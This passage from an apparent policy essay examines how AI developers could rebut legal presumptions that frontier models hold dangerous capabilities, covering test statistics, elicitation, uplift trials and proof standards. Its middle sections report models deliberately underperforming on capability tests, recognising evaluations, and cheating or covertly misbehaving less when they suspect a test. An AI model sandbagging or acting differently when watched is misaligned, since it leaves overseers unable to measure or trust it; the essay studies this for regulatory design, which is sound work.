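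California has given these private rules some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify where developers must set their thresholds or how sure they must be that a model is below one. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to write vague frameworks, which they are less likely to violate than precise ones.

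### The case for letting companies decide

The main argument for self-certification is that the alternative may be no decision at all. In the years after 1958, companies routinely asked the FDA to confirm that their ingredients were GRAS. The agency reviewed only slightly more than 400 substances, even with an expert committee, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, and eventually gave up. American pesticide officials had the same trouble with their backlog.

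Official review is also slow. Under the FDA's new proposal, the agency could take 45 days to accept a notice, 180 days to evaluate it and two extensions of 90 days each, or 405 days in all. Leading AI companies often replace a model sooner than that. If a developer had to wait for an answer before releasing a harmless model, the delay could take up most of the model's useful life.

Developers also usually know more about their products than officials do. New York's officials did not consult the city's technology office when they checked the bias audits. A weak official review can be worse than none, because it gives a poor decision the government's endorsement.

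Self-certification also resolves easy cases with little effort. Many of the 23 employers that said Local Law 144 did not apply to them were probably right, and making each one apply for a ruling would have been a waste. As Wright and colleagues note, regulators commonly let companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

This argument is strongest where there are thousands of cases and each mistake does limited harm. Frontier AI models meet neither condition. Kumar and Manning expect at most a few hundred models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, far fewer than the thousands of substances in food or the employers in New York, and one wrongly exempted model could do a great deal of damage. The need for speed and expertise supports letting developers write the first assessment, but it doesn't support leaving that assessment unchecked.

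### Making somebody test the rebuttal

The easiest improvement is to make the company file its reasons. A New York employer that considers itself exempt now says nothing, so officials can't tell it apart from one that has never heard of the law. If every employer that used such software had to declare which tool it used and how much weight it gave the score, officials could check a sample of the declarations. Failing to file one would also be an offence, which is much easier to prove than a wrong opinion about the law's scope.

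Publication lets other people do some of the checking, as Opera did when it challenged the decision on Edge. But the hidden bias audits suggest that publication can backfire if honest disclosure is riskier than silence. A legislature could deal with this by making the fine for not publishing larger than the likely cost of publishing, or by limiting how far opponents can use what a company discloses.

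Penalties for false statements work best when the statements are specific. A company could defend "Our tool does not substantially assist decisions" for years because it is close to an opinion, whereas "The score counts for 20% of the ranking" is either true or false. An AI developer could likewise certify which tests it ran, how many attempts it allowed the model and what all the results were, instead of certifying that the model is safe. This would still leave open how much the results can prove about a dangerous capability.

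Outside audits help only if auditors can report bad results without losing work. The experts who judged food additives were often outsiders, but the manufacturer or its consultants had chosen them. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported that a plant met the limit when it did not. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had the regulator assign the auditors, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly pass a plant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

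A model's capabilities are harder to measure than pollution, so the same reform might do less for AI. Repeating the measurements would also be harder, because the checker would need the same access to the model as the first auditor. Still, the experiment shows that it matters a great deal who appoints and pays the auditor, and legislators can decide that without solving any scientific problem.

Finally, the law should specify who bears the burden of persuasion when an authority reviews a developer's certificate that a rule does not apply. Suppose a regulator reviews the certificate after a year and finds the evidence evenly balanced, partly because the developer kept poor records. If the regulator must prove the certificate wrong, the developer has shifted that burden to the regulator simply by certifying itself. If the developer must still defend its conclusion, it has a reason to keep good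 records from the start.

Reviews must also be frequent enough to deter false exemptions. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. The fixed maximum fine for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million, though it can be higher for companies with a large turnover. A provider that cared only about money would comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeded the cost of compliance. At the fixed maximum, authorities would have to catch about one false exemption in 37. Reviewing one exemption in 37 would be enough only if every review found the problem. If reviewers noticed only one problem in 17, as New York's did by the comptroller's count, they would have to review nearly half of all exemptions.

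## What capability tests can prove in a rebuttal

A developer that files every test result honestly still has to show what the results prove. A developer with low scores on a few benchmarks could claim that its model scored low, that the model cannot do the dangerous task, or that nobody could get the model to do it, even with better prompting, extra tools or further training. The test records are enough to prove the scores. To prove that the model cannot do the task, the developer also has to show that its tests would have revealed the ability. The last claim covers even methods the developer has never tried.

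The claim a developer needs to prove depends on what the law presumes. If a law presumes that a model has dangerous capabilities because of what people might do with it after release, low test scores alone don't rebut the presumption. Low scores can help more under the EU AI Act, because a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the leading ones.

### What a run of failures shows

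Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is s and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of s at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives s ≈ 3/n.

So 60 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 5%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. If one of the attempts succeeds, these limits rise to about 8% and 1.6%.

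Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because someone who can recognise a correct answer can keep trying. A model with that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 further attempts. So the developer's 300 failures don't rule out a model that would probably succeed for a user who also tried 300 times.

The limit also depends on how the developer chose and reported its attempts. If the model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the developer has 300 failures but has sampled only ten tasks. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, those results are consistent with it succeeding on up to about 26% of similar tasks. Selective reporting weakens the evidence more. A model with a 5% success rate has less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. But a developer that runs 20 batches of 60 has a 61% chance of getting at least one batch without a success, and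 it could submit only that batch.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority fix the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before anyone tests an AI system. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. This order prevents a developer from choosing a threshold its model has already met. But the certificate covers only the chosen range of inputs, and the paper cites research in which minor rewording made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. The method also treats failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do, whereas a person who wants help with a weapon will search for wording that gets the model to comply.

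However many attempts a developer makes with one method, the 3/n rule puts no limit on what a better method could achieve.

### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a model's results can depend heavily on who is using it. They gave people with little biology experience difficult problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A developer whose testers were no better than these novices would underestimate its model's ability.

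A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models with and without their safeguards, and the difference grew with model size in the two model families it covers. Its measure of dangerous ability is indirect because it combines a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its scores on harmless ones. Still, a developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on may be measuring the safeguards, and the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

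Further training can reveal more capability. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), further training closed between 25% and 39% of the gap between four weaker models and a leading one on a set of dangerous chemistry tasks. A developer should therefore leave a margin between its model's score and the level considered dangerous. Suppose its model scores 20 on a test where the leading model scores 70, and officials consider 60 dangerous. Closing 39% of the gap would raise the model's score to about 40, still well below 60. A model that started at 50 would reach about 58, which is too close because other methods might work better.

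Failure at a task after a developer has tried to train the model to do it is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than failure under prompting alone. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, but warns that the training could miss an ability if the model held back during it.

### Deliberate underperformance

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several models strategically underperformed on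 capability tests in research on AI deception. Apollo has an interest in the question because it tests models for AI companies and is arguing for deeper access to them.

A dishonest developer could instruct its model to do badly on capability tests, so that the test records it offers in rebuttal are accurate but misleading. Officials could guard against this by running some of the tests themselves, on a copy of the model that they have checked is the one on sale.

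Researchers can also measure how often testers would notice that a model is hiding an ability. They can do this with an auditing game, in which testers examine models that may be hiding one. AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten detection methods and published the results in December 2025. A regulator could use such games to check whether a test reaches the minimum detection rates calculated earlier.

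By the 3/n reasoning, if testers find the hidden ability in every model that has one, seven such models are enough to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above the 61% needed for the ordinary standard. Clear and convincing proof requires 87%, which takes 22 models, and the cost rule requires 96%, which takes about 70. Testing this many is feasible, at least for small models. The main weakness is that a model researchers have trained to hide something may not resemble one that learned to do so by itself.

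Developers have begun to discuss the problem in their reports. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Even with complete access to its models, Anthropic claims only "unlikely". If officials accepted that claim, it would satisfy a more-likely-than-not standard, but it might not amount to clear and convincing proof.

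### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the findings. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test-awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

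Recognising a test does not necessarily change the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

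In other experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's o3 had a covert misbehaviour rate of 13.2%, which rose to 24.2% when researchers removed such suspicions from its written reasoning. Inserting them lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

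All of these experiments measured how models behaved, not what they were able to do, and none caught a model concealing a dangerous skill. They give reason to doubt that a test detects as much as its designers think, but they don't show how much to lower the estimate. Anthropic's own figures don't show this either. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and linked test-awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did little to estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

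One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, reports that models suspected they were being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. This approach suits problems that come up in everyday conversations. It is harder to apply to weapons, because few ordinary users ask for help with them and the request itself may reveal that it is a test.

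Apollo recommends giving outside testers access to a model's full reasoning and internal states, and permission to train it further. In Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, internal measurements found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while explicit mentions appeared in only 0.8%. A developer that refused this access would be asking officials to trust tests that only it could check properly.

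### Trials with people

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but many laws and company policies are about how much it helps people. Uplift trials measure this directly by comparing participants given access to a model with participants who have only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

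A developer could not use this result to prove that the models did not help, because there were only nine completions. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The researchers then pooled results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. Whether this rebuts a presumption depends on how much help the law presumes. In the table, the developer has the burden of persuasion and the pooled estimate is the only evidence. The first probability in the table is the researchers' own, and the other two follow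 from their range if the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

| Presumed fact | Probability that it is true | More likely than not | Clear and convincing (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models help novices at all | 86% | Developer loses | Developer loses |
| The models raise novices' success rate by at least half | 43% | Developer wins | Developer loses |
| The models at least double novices' success rate | 14% | Developer wins | Developer wins |

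The same trial could therefore fail the ordinary standard or meet a much higher one, depending on a definition that legislators may never have written.

In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' study found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) on problems they solved at a computer. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, some of whom had prompting experience. The two results are compatible, because a model can supply knowledge without manual skill. A legal presumption that models help with planning would be very hard to rebut on this evidence, while a presumption that they help people complete laboratory work would be easier to rebut.

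Both trials used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so neither trial can rebut the presumption of risk for a current model. A new trial would also come too late for some rebuttals, because an EU developer has two weeks to file and Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone.

### Which standard the evidence could meet

A developer can sometimes avoid testing a dangerous task by testing something easier that the task requires. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* takes this approach to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not share. A model that cannot work out its own situation, or reason about how to get around oversight, "very likely" cannot scheme successfully after release. This argument worked for the Gemini models of the time but would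 be harder to make for Gemini 4 Argon, which commented on its evaluator.

This kind of argument can support a strong rebuttal because when a model fails an easier task by a wide margin, better elicitation is less likely to change the result. The argument still depends on the easier task being necessary for the harder one, and on the model having tried.

The table lists grades for typical evidence that a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous capability. The grades are judgements, and they apply when the developer's compute makes the capability fairly likely before this evidence is considered, as in the earlier example with a starting probability of 0.7.

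| Evidence | Burden of production | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores on a few benchmarks, with no record of how hard the developer tried | Usually enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Several hundred failures on varied tasks, with safeguards off, good tools and complete records | Enough | Probably enough | Rarely enough |
| The same, plus unsuccessful further training and confirmation by outside testers with deep access | Enough | Enough | Enough if the model falls well short |
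| Wide failure on much easier tasks that the dangerous one requires, after serious elicitation | Enough | Enough | Usually enough |

The EU already expects developers of the largest models to do much of the work in the lower rows. According to Apollo, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires rigorous evaluations, elicitation that minimises the risk of a model underperforming, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. These duties apply while a rebuttal is pending, so producing good evidence may take less extra work than it seems.

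Critics of a high standard can object that no developer could meet it, because an official can always imagine a better prompt, a new tool or another month of training that the developer has not tried. A legally rebuttable presumption would then be conclusive in practice, and developers of harmless models would pay for tests that could not help them.

The objection is sound for models near the frontier. Tests cannot currently show that such a model lacks an ability it might plausibly have, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic had ruled out the same ability in its earlier models, at least to its own satisfaction. A developer can still meet a high standard of proof for a model that cannot do the easier parts of a task, or for one trained only on weather data.

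Models of intermediate capability are the hardest to judge because they can do the easy tasks but may still be harmless. Under a clear and convincing standard, the presumption would still apply to most of them. Regulators could make the standard fairer by publishing in advance which elicitation methods a developer must try and how large a safety margin it must leave. An official could then reject a rebuttal because the developer skipped a listed method, but not because a better one might exist. When researchers found a better method, the regulator could add it to the list and ask developers to retest.
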